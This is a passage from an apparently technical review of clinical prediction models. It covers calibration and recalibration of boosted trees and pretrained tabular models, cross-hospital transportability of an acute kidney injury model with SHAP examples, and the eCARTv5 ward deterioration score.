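The study's text gives exact figures mainly for FLIC and the pretrained models and plots LightGBM's results, so the limits in the last row come from statements that cover every model. At event rates of 3% and 10%, no model was weakly calibrated in at least 80% of samples at any sample size. At 30%, six combinations of model and rule narrowly reached 80% with 3,000 patients. Four of the six were established methods with the asymmetric rule, and LightGBM may be one of them.

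A stricter standard also required an average error of at most 1.5 percentage points, or 0.45 points at the 3% event rate. This error is the gap between a predicted risk and the average true risk of patients with that prediction. Only TabPFN-3.5 met this standard in 80% of samples, and only for the curved rule at a 30% event rate. LightGBM did not reach 80% in any setting, with or without Platt scaling.

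At the smallest sample size, 200 patients, LightGBM could not be fitted in more than 5% of samples when the event rate was 3%, or about six events per sample. Overall at that size, though, LightGBM with Platt scaling was more accurate than the regression with smooth curves, which had average errors of 4.3 to 5.3 percentage points.

Logistic regression often missed the target even for the simplest rule, where it had the right form, so the choice of method cannot be the whole problem. At an event rate of 3%, a sample of 3,000 patients contains about 90 events, and the estimated weights vary from sample to sample. A formula by Riley and colleagues gives recommended sample sizes of 323 to 1,845 patients for the core scenarios. It is designed for an expected slope of about 0.9, which is the edge of Ebrahim's acceptable range, so many models fitted to samples of the recommended size will fall outside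 that range. Meeting the recommended size limits overfitting on average but does not guarantee that a particular model is calibrated.

The pretrained models helped mainly with small samples. With 200 patients and an event rate of 10%, FLIC's median slope was 0.72 to 0.75. At a slope of 0.74, if the average risk is right, a patient with a predicted risk of 40% has a true risk of roughly 30%. TabPFN-3.5's predictions were slightly too close to the average risk, with median slopes of 1.02 to 1.19 for samples of 200 and 500. Its average error was smaller than FLIC's by more than the chosen margin in only four of the 48 core scenarios, all with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%. The two were equivalent in the other 44.

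The random designs were more favourable to the pretrained models. These models had an average error more than one percentage point smaller than FLIC's in 25% to 38% of designs, mostly those with small samples and many columns, and an error larger by that much in none. A statistical model fitted to these designs did not reproduce most of the results from the 48 fixed scenarios, which suggests that eight columns were too few to represent clinical tables in general.

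TabICLv2's poor results seem to come largely from one setting. By default, it divides the log-odds by 0.9 before calculating the risk, which makes the predictions more extreme. When Ebrahim changed the divisor to 1, with 3,000 patients and an event rate of 10%, the share of models that achieved weak calibration rose from 8–13% to 62–71%. A hospital that uses the default setting can therefore get poor probabilities from an otherwise good model.

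### Recalibration and real patients

Ebrahim also tested recalibration with 100 or 500 extra patients and repeated the comparison on four real datasets covering stroke, injury with bleeding, sepsis and intensive care. For two of the real outcomes, the event rate differed sharply between the training patients and the test patients. In the stroke data, 80% of British patients had died or were dependent on others after six months, compared with 55% elsewhere. In the sepsis data, 4.9% of the training patients died, compared with 19% of the test patients.

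Every model was miscalibrated after these changes, including LightGBM with Platt scaling. The median intercepts were between −1.1 and −1.5 for stroke and between 1.2 and 1.5 for sepsis, so the predicted odds were at least three times too high or too low. Training on more patients did not help. The event-rate formula gives −1.19 and 1.52 for these two changes, close to the observed errors. The columns apparently explained little of the difference between the groups. This is unsurprising for sepsis, where the models had only age, sex and the number of episodes.

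The table shows how logistic recalibration affected the average error in several situations. For the real patients, the error is an estimate from their outcomes.

| Model and training data | Patients used to recalibrate | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| FLIC, 200 simulated patients, 3% event rate | 500 | 1.9 before, 0.8 after |
| TabPFN-3.5, 500 simulated patients, 10% event rate | 100 | 1.5 before, 3.5 after |
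| FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2, 3,000 simulated patients | 500 | 0.4 to 1.1 higher after |
| Stroke, event rate 80% then 55% | 500 | 20–22 before, 1.4–2.3 after |
| Sepsis, event rate 4.9% then 19% | 500 | 12–14 before, 2.5–3.3 after |

Recalibration with 500 patients removed most of the error when the error was large. It made predictions worse when the model had been trained on 3,000 patients from the same population, because 500 patients give a less precise estimate of the intercept and slope than the original data. With 100 patients, recalibration usually made the simulated predictions worse, and it removed less of the error in the real data. Isotonic regression performed worst in the simulated comparison with both 100 and 500 patients.

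These recalibration tests covered FLIC and the pretrained models but not LightGBM. Recalibration uses only predicted risks and outcomes, so a wrong event rate should be as easy to correct in LightGBM as in the other models. It is less certain how well recalibrating on 500 patients would correct LightGBM's other errors.

Predictions could be too extreme even without a large change in the event rate. For the injury data, Ebrahim trained the models on some hospitals and tested them on 74 others. With 3,000 training patients, every model had a median calibration slope between 0.70 and 0.85.

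### How far the simulation applies to hospital tables

The core scenarios had eight columns and no missing values, whereas a hospital table can have more than a thousand columns and many blanks. The simulated risks also changed smoothly, which suits logistic regression, and had none of the abrupt steps that give trees an advantage.

The largest core samples had 3,000 patients, whereas the Japanese readmission data and Duke's table each contained thousands of events, so Ebrahim's results do not show that LightGBM would be poorly calibrated on datasets that large. They are most relevant to a hospital building a model from its own few thousand patients or for a single rare disease.

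The margins for calling two models equivalent were wide. Their average errors could differ by one percentage point, or 0.3 points at an event rate of 3%. In 12 of the 48 core scenarios, even a model that predicted the true risks counted only as equivalent to FLIC. Models called equivalent can therefore still differ enough to matter to a ward with a low alert threshold. Ebrahim labelled the real-data results exploratory because that part of the study departed from the registered plan in several ways. For example, the injury data had no dates, so a planned split by time became a split by hospital.

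### Before acting on a probability

A user should first check whether the developers weighted the events, balanced the classes or used label smoothing when they trained the model. If they did, the output is not a probability until someone has corrected it. The outcome and the time window also have to match the decision. A 10% risk of death within 48 hours calls for a different response from a 10% risk of death during the whole stay.

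The next check is whether the average predicted risk matches the observed event rate. Suppose the predicted risks of 1,000 recent local patients add up to 100 events, and 53 occur. Chance would typically move the count by about 10, so the model is overestimating risk. Even if the average is right, the predictions can be too spread out or too close together, so the user also needs the calibration slope and a comparison of predicted and observed risk near the decision threshold. If the ward acts at 10%, the patients with predictions between 5% and 15% matter most for that comparison.

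Statistical tests can help detect miscalibration, but a model that passes one may still be poorly calibrated. Ebrahim recalibrated models when one test found miscalibration, then used a second test to look for remaining errors. Only about half of the recalibrated models that passed the second test were adequately calibrated. Ebrahim had developed the second test, so the result is unlikely to reflect bias against it.

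If the check finds a clear error, logistic recalibration on at least 500 local patients is a reasonable first step, provided they include enough events. At a 10% event rate, 500 patients would include about 50 events. At Duke's rate of 0.6% per row, 500 rows would include about three, and a hospital would need more than 8,000 rows to get 50. The hospital should then test the corrected model on other patients and count how many of them would cross the alert threshold, because recalibration can change the number of alerts even when the ranking of patients stays the same.

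A well-calibrated model can also be wrong about individual patients' risks. A model that gives everyone the average risk of 10% is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to watch. A more detailed model can still predict 10% for two kinds of patient whose true risks are 5% and 15%. Recalibration cannot separate them, because it uses only the predicted risk, which is the same for both. A doctor who knows something important that is missing from the model's inputs, such as a lactate result that the laboratory has not yet filed, has good reason to depart from the predicted risk.

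## Acute kidney injury in six health systems: what happens at another hospital

Recalibration can correct the size of a model's predicted risks, but it doesn't change the order in which the model ranks patients, so a model that ranks patients poorly at a new hospital needs a different fix. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested a boosted-tree model from one American health system at five others, measured how much its ranking worsened, and looked for the reasons.

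Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that affects 10–15% of hospital patients. It has no specific treatment, only supportive care and dialysis. An early warning is useful mainly because doctors can still adjust fluids and avoid drugs that damage the kidneys.

### One model in six health systems

The team trained the model on 153,821 hospital stays at the University of Kansas Medical Center from 2010 to 2018. Each day of a stay, up to the seventh, was one row of data, and the model predicted kidney injury in the next 48 hours. Kidney injury is defined by creatinine, so a rise from 0.9 to 1.4 mg/dL within a week counts as mild, and a rise to 1.8, twice the starting value, counts as moderate. Moderate-to-severe injury occurred in 2.1% of the Kansas stays.

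All six systems already stored their records in the same research format, which should have made it easier to use a model from one system in another. The team took nearly everything in that format, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and laboratory results. This produced 38,920 columns, of which only 1,933 existed in all six systems.

The table shows AUROCs for moderate-to-severe injury within 48 hours. The Kansas test used stays from 2017 onwards, which the team had kept out of training. The two methods' lowest results may come from different health systems, and so may their highest.

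| Test patients | Boosted trees | LASSO regression |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas, later years | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Other systems, lowest | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Other systems, highest | 0.80 | 0.71 |

At the best of the five other systems, the boosted trees ranked patients almost as well as in Kansas. At the worst, their AUROC was 0.13 lower than in Kansas, and for all five combined it was 0.70. The trees kept their advantage over the regression at some systems but may have lost it at others, and a hospital could not have told from the Kansas result alone which to expect.

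The team then trained a new model at each system on local data. At one system, the AUROC for injury of any severity rose from 0.71 with the Kansas model to 0.83 with the local one. For injury within 24 hours, the Kansas model scored between 0.66 and 0.81 at the five systems, and the local models scored between 0.83 and 0.89, so the patients were not unusually hard to predict. Part of the gain probably came from local-only columns that the Kansas model could not have used.

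Models don't always perform worse at another hospital. *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score* (2020) reports on a simplified boosted-tree model for the same outcome. Its AUROC was 0.86 at the University of Chicago and 0.85 and 0.86 at two other health systems with 447,508 admissions between them, although the rate of injury ranged from 1.4% to 3.4% across the three. All three systems are in the Chicago area, which may have helped. A simplified model is also less likely to depend on a variable that another hospital lacks.

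### SHAP values, with two columns

Song and colleagues used SHAP values to examine how their models made predictions. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced these values in 2017 to divide one patient's score among the model's input columns. Suppose a small boosted model uses two yes-or-no columns, one for whether creatinine has started to rise and one for whether the patient has had vancomycin, an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys. Each of the four combinations of answers applies to a quarter of the patients.

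| Patients | Score (log-odds) | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| Vancomycin only | −3.6 | 2.7% |
| Creatinine rise only | −2.4 | 8.3% |
| Both | −1.2 | 23.1% |

The average score is −2.8, and a patient with both vancomycin and a creatinine rise scores −1.2, so the SHAP values for the two columns must add up to 1.6. The calculation reveals one column at a time and averages over whatever is still unknown. If it reveals vancomycin first, the expected score is the average of −3.6 and −1.2, or −2.4, so vancomycin contributes 0.4 and the creatinine rise contributes the remaining 1.2. Revealing the creatinine rise first gives different amounts because the two columns interact. Each column's SHAP value is its average contribution over both orders.

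| Column revealed first | Vancomycin | Creatinine rise |
|---|---|---|
| Vancomycin | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Creatinine rise | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The contributions sum exactly to the prediction: −2.8 + 0.5 + 1.1 = −1.2. On the odds scale, vancomycin multiplies this patient's predicted odds by 1.6 and the creatinine rise multiplies them by 3.0. Ten columns can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, but for trees a faster algorithm computes the contributions from the branches.

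SHAP values also depend on the patients used as the reference. If a hospital gave every patient vancomycin and half of them had a creatinine rise, the average score there would be −2.4. With these patients as the reference, the same patient and model would have a SHAP value of 0 for vancomycin and 1.2 for the creatinine rise. The predicted risk would still be 23.1%.

### Risk factors that changed between hospitals

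In the Kansas model, a creatinine rise of more than 0.5 mg/dL added about 4 to the log-odds of moderate-to-severe injury, which multiplies the odds by about 55. Vancomycin added at least 0.6, and a chest X-ray added 0.3. X-rays do not injure the kidneys, but Song and colleagues found that patients who had one had about three times the odds of receiving intensive care or needing a breathing tube, so this variable probably reflects how ill the patient was.

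A SHAP value therefore describes how the model uses a column, not what would happen if doctors changed it. Cancelling the X-ray would lower the predicted risk and leave the kidneys as they were. Vancomycin is a harder case because it can damage the kidneys, but doctors also give it for serious infections, which can damage them too. The value of 0.6 can include both effects, and the calculation does not separate them.

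The explanations were more useful for comparing hospitals. The team calculated SHAP values for each system's local model to see which columns mattered and in which direction. Creatinine, age, height, body mass index, haemoglobin and a clotting test were important in all six systems, while many drug and laboratory columns mattered at only one or two.

Some shared variables also had different effects across systems. In five of the systems, younger patients tended to have a higher risk of moderate-to-severe injury, but at the sixth, age had no clear effect. In models without creatinine and urea, the two standard kidney markers, haemoglobin had opposite effects at two systems and no significant effect at the other four. A biological difference between two American hospitals is unlikely to explain this reversal. Song and colleagues found that one of the two had systematically higher haemoglobin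 readings among its moderate-to-severe cases, which suggests a difference in the patients or in how the data were recorded. A model that learned the haemoglobin effect at one of these hospitals would shift some predictions in the wrong direction at the other.

### Patients, event rates, tests and codes

Patients over 65 accounted for 36% of the Kansas stays, but 60% at one of the other systems and 21% at another. The model includes age, so a different age mix need not cause errors by itself. Errors are more likely when the new patients have a different kind of illness. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* describes an XGBoost model trained on patients with long-lasting critical illness. Its AUROC was 0.753 on similar patients and 0.474 on acutely ill ones, slightly worse than guessing.

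A different event rate alone mainly affects calibration and positive predictive value, not the AUROC. But a different recorded rate can also mean that the hospital looks for the event differently. In *Machine Learning Algorithms to Predict Venous Thromboembolism in Patients With Sepsis*, a LightGBM model for blood clots had an AUROC of 0.956 in Boston, where the recorded rate was 3.35%, and 0.786 at a second hospital, where it was 9.15%. The Boston labels came from billing codes, so the model had learned to predict clots that someone had already suspected. The second hospital screened high-risk patients with ultrasound and so also found clots without symptoms. It had only 30 clots, so the size of the drop in AUROC is uncertain.

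Test-ordering habits differ just as much. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) compared intensive-care records from Dresden and Boston in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*. The figures are the percentages of patients with no recorded value for a given measurement.

| Measurement | Boston | Dresden |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 40.0% | 0.3% |
| Albumin | 73.2% | 28.6% |
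| Respiratory rate | 0.2% | 41.9% |

A lactate order can therefore help to predict risk in Boston, but hardly at all in Dresden, where nearly everyone has one.

Differences in codes and units are the least medical reason a model loses performance at another hospital, and perhaps the easiest to fix. The second most important column in the Kansas model was a single code for injectable vancomycin. The other five systems all gave the drug but recorded it under other codes, so the Kansas model treated every patient there as if they had never received it. Glucose had a similar problem because laboratory tests and bedside strips have separate codes. A shared database format sets where a drug code goes, but hospitals can still choose different codes for the same drug.

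### How a tree goes wrong without an error message

When a patient's value is missing, boosted trees send the patient down a branch learned from the training hospital's data. Suppose that hospital has 1,000 patients and the tree splits on lactate at 2.2 mmol/L.

| Lactate | Patients | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Not measured | 400 | 2% |
| Up to 2.2 | 400 | 6% |
| Above 2.2 | 200 | 20% |

The tree puts patients with no lactate measurement in the left leaf, along with those whose results are normal, and the average risk in that leaf is 4%. A second hospital has the same kinds of patient, but its outside laboratory sends results as scanned documents that never reach the table. All 1,000 patients therefore go into the left leaf and get a predicted risk of 4%. Their true average risk is 7.2%, and it is 20% for the 200 with a high lactate. Recalibration would correct the average, but this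 split can no longer identify those 200.

A tree can also learn a default direction from very few patients. Only about 200 of the 94,458 Boston stays lacked a respiratory rate, so a tree trained there would learn from those 200 where to send missing values. In Dresden, the same rule would decide the path of more than 10,000 patients. Bohlen and colleagues avoided this by filling in missing values before training.

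A difference in units can also cause a tree to make wrong predictions without any obvious sign of error. Dresden recorded glucose in mmol/L and Boston in mg/dL, and one mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL. If Bohlen and colleagues had not converted the values, a dangerously high 22 mmol/L would have entered the Boston model as 22 mg/dL, which is dangerously low.

Genuine extreme values are less harmful, because a tree's prediction stays constant beyond its last cut. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, describe this as a conservative way to handle a shift, but the prediction can still be wrong. For example, a pulse of 140 is normal for an infant, but a tree trained on adults would put the infant in the same leaf as an adult whose heart is racing.

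### Estimating the loss in advance

Song and colleagues also looked for a way to predict how well a model would travel before anyone had collected outcomes at the new hospital. Their measure, the adjusted maximum mean discrepancy, compares the values in each important column at the two places:

distance = (average similarity of two patients at the first hospital) + (average similarity of two patients at the second) − 2 × (average similarity of one patient from each)

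Suppose similarity is 1 when two patients have the same value and 0 otherwise. If half the patients at both hospitals receive a drug, the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5, or zero. If the second hospital never records the drug, the distance is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.5. The actual measure uses a smoother definition of similarity and gives more weight to columns that matter more to the model. It fills an absent column with values that would be rare at the first hospital, so a missing column adds more to the distance than one whose values have shifted.

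With the 13 most important columns, the distance had a correlation of 0.95 with the loss of AUROC at the other systems. The fitted line was:

loss of AUROC = 0.344 × distance − 0.018

At a distance of 0.3, the predicted loss is 0.085, which would take the Kansas model from 0.81 to about 0.72. But the team fitted the line to only five health systems and chose the number of columns that gave the best correlation on those same systems. When the team repeated the analysis with each system as the starting point and with three kinds of model, the average slope was 0.257, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.44. At a distance of 0.3, that interval corresponds to a loss between 0.01 and 0.12.

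The measure also compares only the values in each column, not their relation to the outcome. If two hospitals had identical haemoglobin values but opposite links between haemoglobin and kidney injury, the distance for that column would be zero. The measure is probably most useful as a warning, since a large distance on an important column, such as the vancomycin code, shows a hospital what to check before using the model.

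### From one Boston hospital to 200 others

Many recent studies train LightGBM models on MIMIC-IV, which comes from one Boston hospital, and test them on eICU, which covers more than 200 other American hospitals. In *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026) predicted death in hospital among intensive-care patients with strokes, head injuries and other serious neurological conditions. In *Prediction of Moderate-to-Severe Sepsis-Associated Acute Kidney Injury*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2025) predicted kidney injury in patients with sepsis and also tested their models on 210 patients in Hainan, China. Both teams used data from the first 24 hours of intensive care. The table shows the models' AUROCs; TabNet is a neural network designed for tabular data.

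| Outcome | Model | Boston | eICU | Hainan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, neurological patients | LightGBM | 0.841 | 0.801 | – |
| | Plain neural network | 0.804 | 0.767 | – |
| | Logistic regression | 0.790 | 0.754 | – |
| Kidney injury at 48 hours | LightGBM | 0.839 | 0.770 | 0.793 |
| | TabNet | 0.837 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.819 | 0.729 | 0.672 |
| Kidney injury at 7 days | LightGBM | 0.834 | 0.720 | 0.773 |
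| | TabNet | 0.832 | 0.703 | 0.622 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.815 | 0.678 | 0.662 |

For the neurological patients, all three methods lost about 0.04, so LightGBM remained the best of the three. Its calibration slope fell from 0.91 to 0.84, so its predictions, already slightly too extreme in Boston, became more so. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning‐Based Clinical Prediction Model* reports a similar external slope for LightGBM, 0.853 even after Platt scaling, in patients with brain haemorrhage and low platelet counts.

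The Brier scores in eICU were 0.101 for LightGBM, 0.112 for the network and 0.114 for the regression. Predicting the eICU death rate of 13.1% for every patient would also have scored 0.114. By this measure, errors in the size of the regression's predictions cancelled out the benefit of its ability to rank patients at the new hospitals.

LightGBM flagged eICU patients using the threshold chosen in Boston, and 30% of them died, compared with 37% of flagged patients in Boston. Cheng and colleagues warn against using such a flag to limit treatment, since most flagged patients survived. Many deaths after brain injury follow a decision to withdraw life support, which doctors base partly on age and level of consciousness, both of which are model inputs. The model may therefore have learned when Boston's doctors withdraw life support as well as which patients would have died anyway, and doctors at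 other hospitals may decide differently.

In Hainan, the logistic regression for kidney injury at 48 hours flagged all 210 patients, including the 68 who did not have the outcome. One possible cause is a column with values far from those in Boston, which can push every linear prediction in the same direction. LightGBM had an AUROC of 0.793, but at the old threshold it still flagged about three quarters of those 68, so it was hardly more usable as an alert.

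Boosted trees can lose their advantage over logistic regression at another hospital. In *Using interpretable machine learning model to predict lymph node metastasis*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 442 Chinese men with prostate cancer, 64 of whom had cancer in the lymph nodes. On other patients at the same hospital, LightGBM had an AUROC of 0.861 and logistic regression 0.830. At a second hospital, the AUROCs were 0.815 and 0.808, a difference that was not significant, and logistic regression had the better Brier score (0.1045 against 0.1092). With only 64 events, LightGBM may have learned patterns specific to the first hospital's patients. The team also balanced the classes with SMOTE, which can distort the predicted probabilities of either method.

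### Do neural networks travel better?

These comparisons give no evidence that deep models keep their performance at another hospital better than boosted trees do. The plain network in Cheng and colleagues' study started with lower performance than LightGBM and lost about as much. TabNet matched LightGBM in eICU for kidney injury at 48 hours but fell behind at seven days. Its much larger drop in Hainan is weak evidence because the seven-day sample there included only 39 patients without the outcome. When John and colleagues tested models across eleven databases, two neural networks lost more performance than regression or XGBoost.

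Bohlen and colleagues trained models in Dresden and tested them in Boston, and vice versa, to predict death, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission to intensive care. They used 28 routine measurements and left out drugs and other treatments because these depend on local habits. Their six models fell into three groups: logistic regression and a single decision tree; two additive models, which can learn a curve for each measurement but no interactions; and XGBoost and a plain neural network. The first two groups kept significantly more of their performance at the other hospital than the third.

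The explainable boosting machine, one of the additive models, is made of boosted trees, so the result counts against learning many interactions more than against boosting. An interaction between lactate and respiratory rate may depend on which patients have them measured, which differs between Dresden and Boston. The finding conflicts with the eICU results, where LightGBM still outperformed regression. Bohlen and colleagues had only two hospitals, and their significance tests treat 25 overlapping evaluations as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. A team planning to share a model could reasonably test an additive version alongside the full one.

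Pang and colleagues found that a patient-record network pretrained at Stanford was less accurate at Columbia, although pretrained models might be expected to work better at other hospitals because they learn general patterns from many records. Such a network has a fixed list of codes, so it can miss a drug recorded under an unfamiliar code, as the Kansas model missed vancomycin. Conventional neural networks did lead on tables split by group in BeyondArena's general benchmark, but that result covers many subjects besides medicine.

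Researchers at Stanford have also tested whether pretraining protects a model against changes over time. They pretrained two CLMBR-type networks on patients admitted from 2009 to 2012 and used the networks' output to predict death, long stays, readmission and transfer to intensive care up to 2021. The main baseline was logistic regression on event counts, not boosted trees. The pretrained models generally ranked patients better than the baseline in both the early and the late years, except for readmission. However, long stays were the only outcome for which their AUROC declined clearly less than the baseline's, and in 2017–2021 their calibration was worse than the baseline's for death and readmission. The results were broadly similar when LightGBM replaced logistic regression on both the counts and the networks' output.

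### Training on several hospitals

Medical patterns can't be distinguished from local habits using one hospital's data, but data from many hospitals show which patterns recur. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, found that a single model trained across many eICU hospitals transferred well to hospitals outside its training data, even compared with models retrained on each hospital's own data. Holding out whole hospitals during development also gave a reasonable estimate of performance at a new one, which a random split of patients does not.

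Pooling can also spare hospitals from training their own models. Three Dutch hospitals use a machine-learning model to judge whether patients can safely leave intensive care, each with a version trained on its own records. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* tests a shared version and notes that local training takes time and money, and that smaller hospitals may have too few patients for it.

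Pooling data from many hospitals works less well when the outcome is a local decision. In *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index*, models trained on many hospitals predicted whether a child would need intensive care. They did much worse at one hospital than models trained there with the same method and columns. Whether a child goes to intensive care depends on free beds, staffing and local rules as well as on illness, and a model can't learn one hospital's rules from other hospitals' data. Outcomes based on death or creatinine are less affected by this problem.

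Londschien and colleagues went further and changed what the trees minimise. They combined nine intensive-care databases from three continents, with 400,000 patients, and built a version of LightGBM that penalises errors shared by a whole database. For predicting a quantity such as creatinine, it minimises this sum over the databases:

Σ [ sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × n × (average error)² ]

Here n is the number of observations in the database. With γ = 1, this is ordinary boosting. A larger γ adds a penalty when the model's predictions are too high on average in one database and too low in another, which discourages the model from relying on patterns that differ between them. For example, drugs that raise blood pressure do so everywhere, but how strongly their use is associated with death depends on how readily doctors prescribe them.

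The penalty reduced the squared error for creatinine by about 1% in four of the nine databases and by about 3% at a Chinese children's hospital. These gains are small, but for some databases, matching them by training only on local patients would have required about twice as many patients. The gains also assume a well-chosen γ. The team found no reliable way to choose γ in advance, and its standard method picked values that were too low for the most unusual hospitals.

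### Updating an old model

A hospital with some data of its own can keep the structure of an outside model and adjust the rest. Londschien and colleagues send the local patients through the existing trees and calculate what each leaf's value would be for them. The new value is a mixture:

new leaf value = d × old value + (1 − d) × local value

If the old value is 0.8, the local patients alone would give 0.4, and d is 0.5, the leaf gets 0.6. A leaf that no local patient reaches keeps its old value. Because the cuts stay the same, the method needs less data than growing new trees. However, it cannot repair a cut in the wrong units or add a column that only the new hospital has. LightGBM has a similar built-in refitting function.

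What a hospital should do depends on how much local data it has. Londschien and colleagues got the best results by using the outside model unchanged when they had very few local patients, adjusting its leaves when they had more, and training only on local data when they had many. The number of patients needed to switch approaches depended on how different the hospital was. At the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match a model trained on hundreds of thousands of mostly adult patients. Bohlen and colleagues, who varied the Dresden sample from 250 to 16,000 patients, add that simple models suit small local datasets and that complex models do best locally only when the dataset is large.

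A model also becomes outdated at the hospital where it was trained. Another team used Kansas records to train boosted trees for kidney injury on patients from 2010 and 2011, then tested them on each later year. Over this period, the share of patients with any kidney injury fell from 16.9% to 12.8%. The advantage of a newly trained model over the old one grew steadily but never exceeded 0.051 in AUROC. The gap was larger when the earlier Kansas model was moved to some other health systems. Its AUROC was 0.12 below a local model's at one system for injury within 48 hours, and at least 0.17 below at the worst system for injury within 24 hours. The comparison is rough because the study of later years excluded creatinine from the model's inputs, but it suggests that a few years at the same hospital can affect performance less than a move to another.

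The team's remedy, TransferGBM, combines two boosted models. One starts from the old trees and continues training on the new year's patients. The other trains only on the new patients and can use columns that did not exist before. A logistic regression learns how much weight to give each model's prediction. When the team used only a quarter of the new data, the unchanged old model predicted injury of any severity better than a new model until 2014, but worse from 2015 on. TransferGBM had a higher AUROC than either, whatever the amount of new data.

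The published comparison tested only how well the combined model ranks patients at a single health system, so its probabilities would still need checking. The same approach could in principle adapt a model from another hospital. *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models* describes retraining models for a Chinese hospital whose patients differed from Boston's in most characteristics. In *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025), adapting XGBoost and regression models from one diagnosis group to another within eICU often gave better calibration than using them unchanged.

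## eCARTv5: a boosted-tree warning score in hospital use

eCARTv5 is a boosted-tree model that scores adult patients on American hospital wards and warns staff when one of them may soon need intensive care or die. Dana Edelson and Matthew Churpek developed it and its predecessors at the University of Chicago, and the company AgileMD sells it. Researchers have tested it at other hospitals and on live data, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed it, and early figures on patient deaths are available.

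### Building the model

Churpek, Carey and colleagues trained eCARTv5 on 901,491 admissions to seven Illinois hospitals between 2006 and 2022 (*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, 2025). The model predicts whether a patient will be transferred from the ward to intensive care, or die on the ward, within 24 hours of a score. Its 97 inputs cover age, vital signs, laboratory results, the time of day, and details nurses record, such as how much oxygen a patient is receiving. Several inputs summarise the previous day, and two of these, the highest respiratory rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure, were among the four most important inputs.

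For training, the team divided each stay into eight-hour blocks and used the data at the start of each block to predict an event within it. The blocks kept the sickest patients, whom nurses measure most often, from supplying too many of the rows. When a patient had no new value, the team carried the last one forward, but only for 24 hours with lactate and blood gases, which can change quickly. The team left any remaining gaps blank.

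The team also discarded training rows without an event until half of the remaining rows had one, reasoning that trees can perform poorly when events are rare. Andersen and colleagues found that balancing the data this way didn't improve performance on their ten clinical datasets, and it inflates the model's raw risk estimates.

### Tests at 21 other hospitals

Churpek and colleagues first tested the finished model on 1,769,461 past admissions to 21 hospitals in three health systems across Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island. They then ran it live on 205,946 admissions to the same hospitals in 2023 and 2024. (An earlier preprint included only 46,330 live admissions.) The AUROC was 0.834 on the past admissions and 0.828 on the live ones.

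Both figures are for the combined outcome of death or transfer. For death alone within 24 hours, the AUROC was 0.923 on past admissions and 0.913 on live ones, according to the clearance documents in Innolitics' *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite (“eCART”)*. Transfers are probably harder to predict because they also depend on free beds and doctors' decisions.

Among the patient groups tested, the AUROC was lowest for people with heart failure (0.810) and highest for obstetric patients (0.909). It was 0.861 for patients aged 18 to 33 and 0.822 for those aged 65 to 78. It was nearly the same for Black patients (0.831) and white patients (0.833).

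The previous clinical version, eCARTv2, had an AUROC of 0.775 on the past admissions. The paper's results by health system appear to contain an error. In the largest system, the reported AUROC is slightly higher for eCARTv2 than for eCARTv5 (0.812 against 0.807), which contradicts the statement in the text that eCARTv5 did best in every hospital. For the other three scores in the study, the average across the three systems, weighted by number of observations, almost exactly matches the overall AUROC. For eCARTv2, it matches only if the values for the second and third systems are swapped, and eCARTv5 then leads in every system.

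The live test also measured how the model's performance differed between live data and stored records, a problem illustrated by Mrs Keller's late lactate result. For 162,335 admissions, the team compared the scores staff could have seen at the time with scores calculated later from the stored records. The AUROC was 0.817 for the live scores and 0.825 for the later ones. Nurses sometimes correct a value or enter a vital sign with an earlier time, so the stored record can include data that wasn't available when the live score was calculated.

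### From a probability to a score out of 100

Staff see a score from 0 to 100, which AgileMD bases on specificity, the share of observations without deterioration that fall below a given threshold. In effect, the conversion is:

score = 100 × share of event-free observations with a lower predicted risk

If 930 of 1,000 event-free observations in the reference data have a lower predicted risk than Mrs Keller, her score is 93. The published results fit this reading, since specificity was 93.1% at a threshold of 93 and 96.9% at a threshold of 97.

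The conversion keeps patients in the same order, so it leaves the AUROC almost unchanged. It also removes the inflation caused by discarding training rows, but it loses the size of the risk. The table, calculated from the counts in the clearance documents, shows how unevenly risk is spread over the scale.

| Score | Share of observations | Deterioration within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Below 93 | 92.5% | 0.7% |
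| 93 to 96 | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| 97 or more | 3.6% | 14.2% |

A score of 93 therefore doesn't mean a 93% risk, and a rise from 93 to 97 matters far more than a rise from 50 to 54, so the display also gives the odds of deterioration observed at each score. In the live test, the calibration intercept was 0.36 and the slope 1.07. If both come from the same regression, a predicted risk of 1% was about right, while a predicted 20% corresponded to an actual risk of about 25%. This fits the paper's description, in which predicted and actual risk agreed well at low scores but the model underestimated risk at high ones.

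The specificity of 93% also applies only to patients like those in the reference data. The next table shows how the threshold of 93 performs in different patient groups.

| Patients | Observations flagged | Events caught | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.5% | 51.8% | 9.0% |
| COVID-19 | 16.6% | 69.6% | 9.6% |
| Heart failure | 11.2% | 53.9% | 10.6% |
| Black | 6.5% | 48.1% | 8.7% |
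| White | 7.7% | 52.3% | 9.1% |

The model ranks patients by risk about equally well in both racial groups, but at this threshold it detects a smaller share of events among Black patients than among white patients.

### The same threshold on two wards

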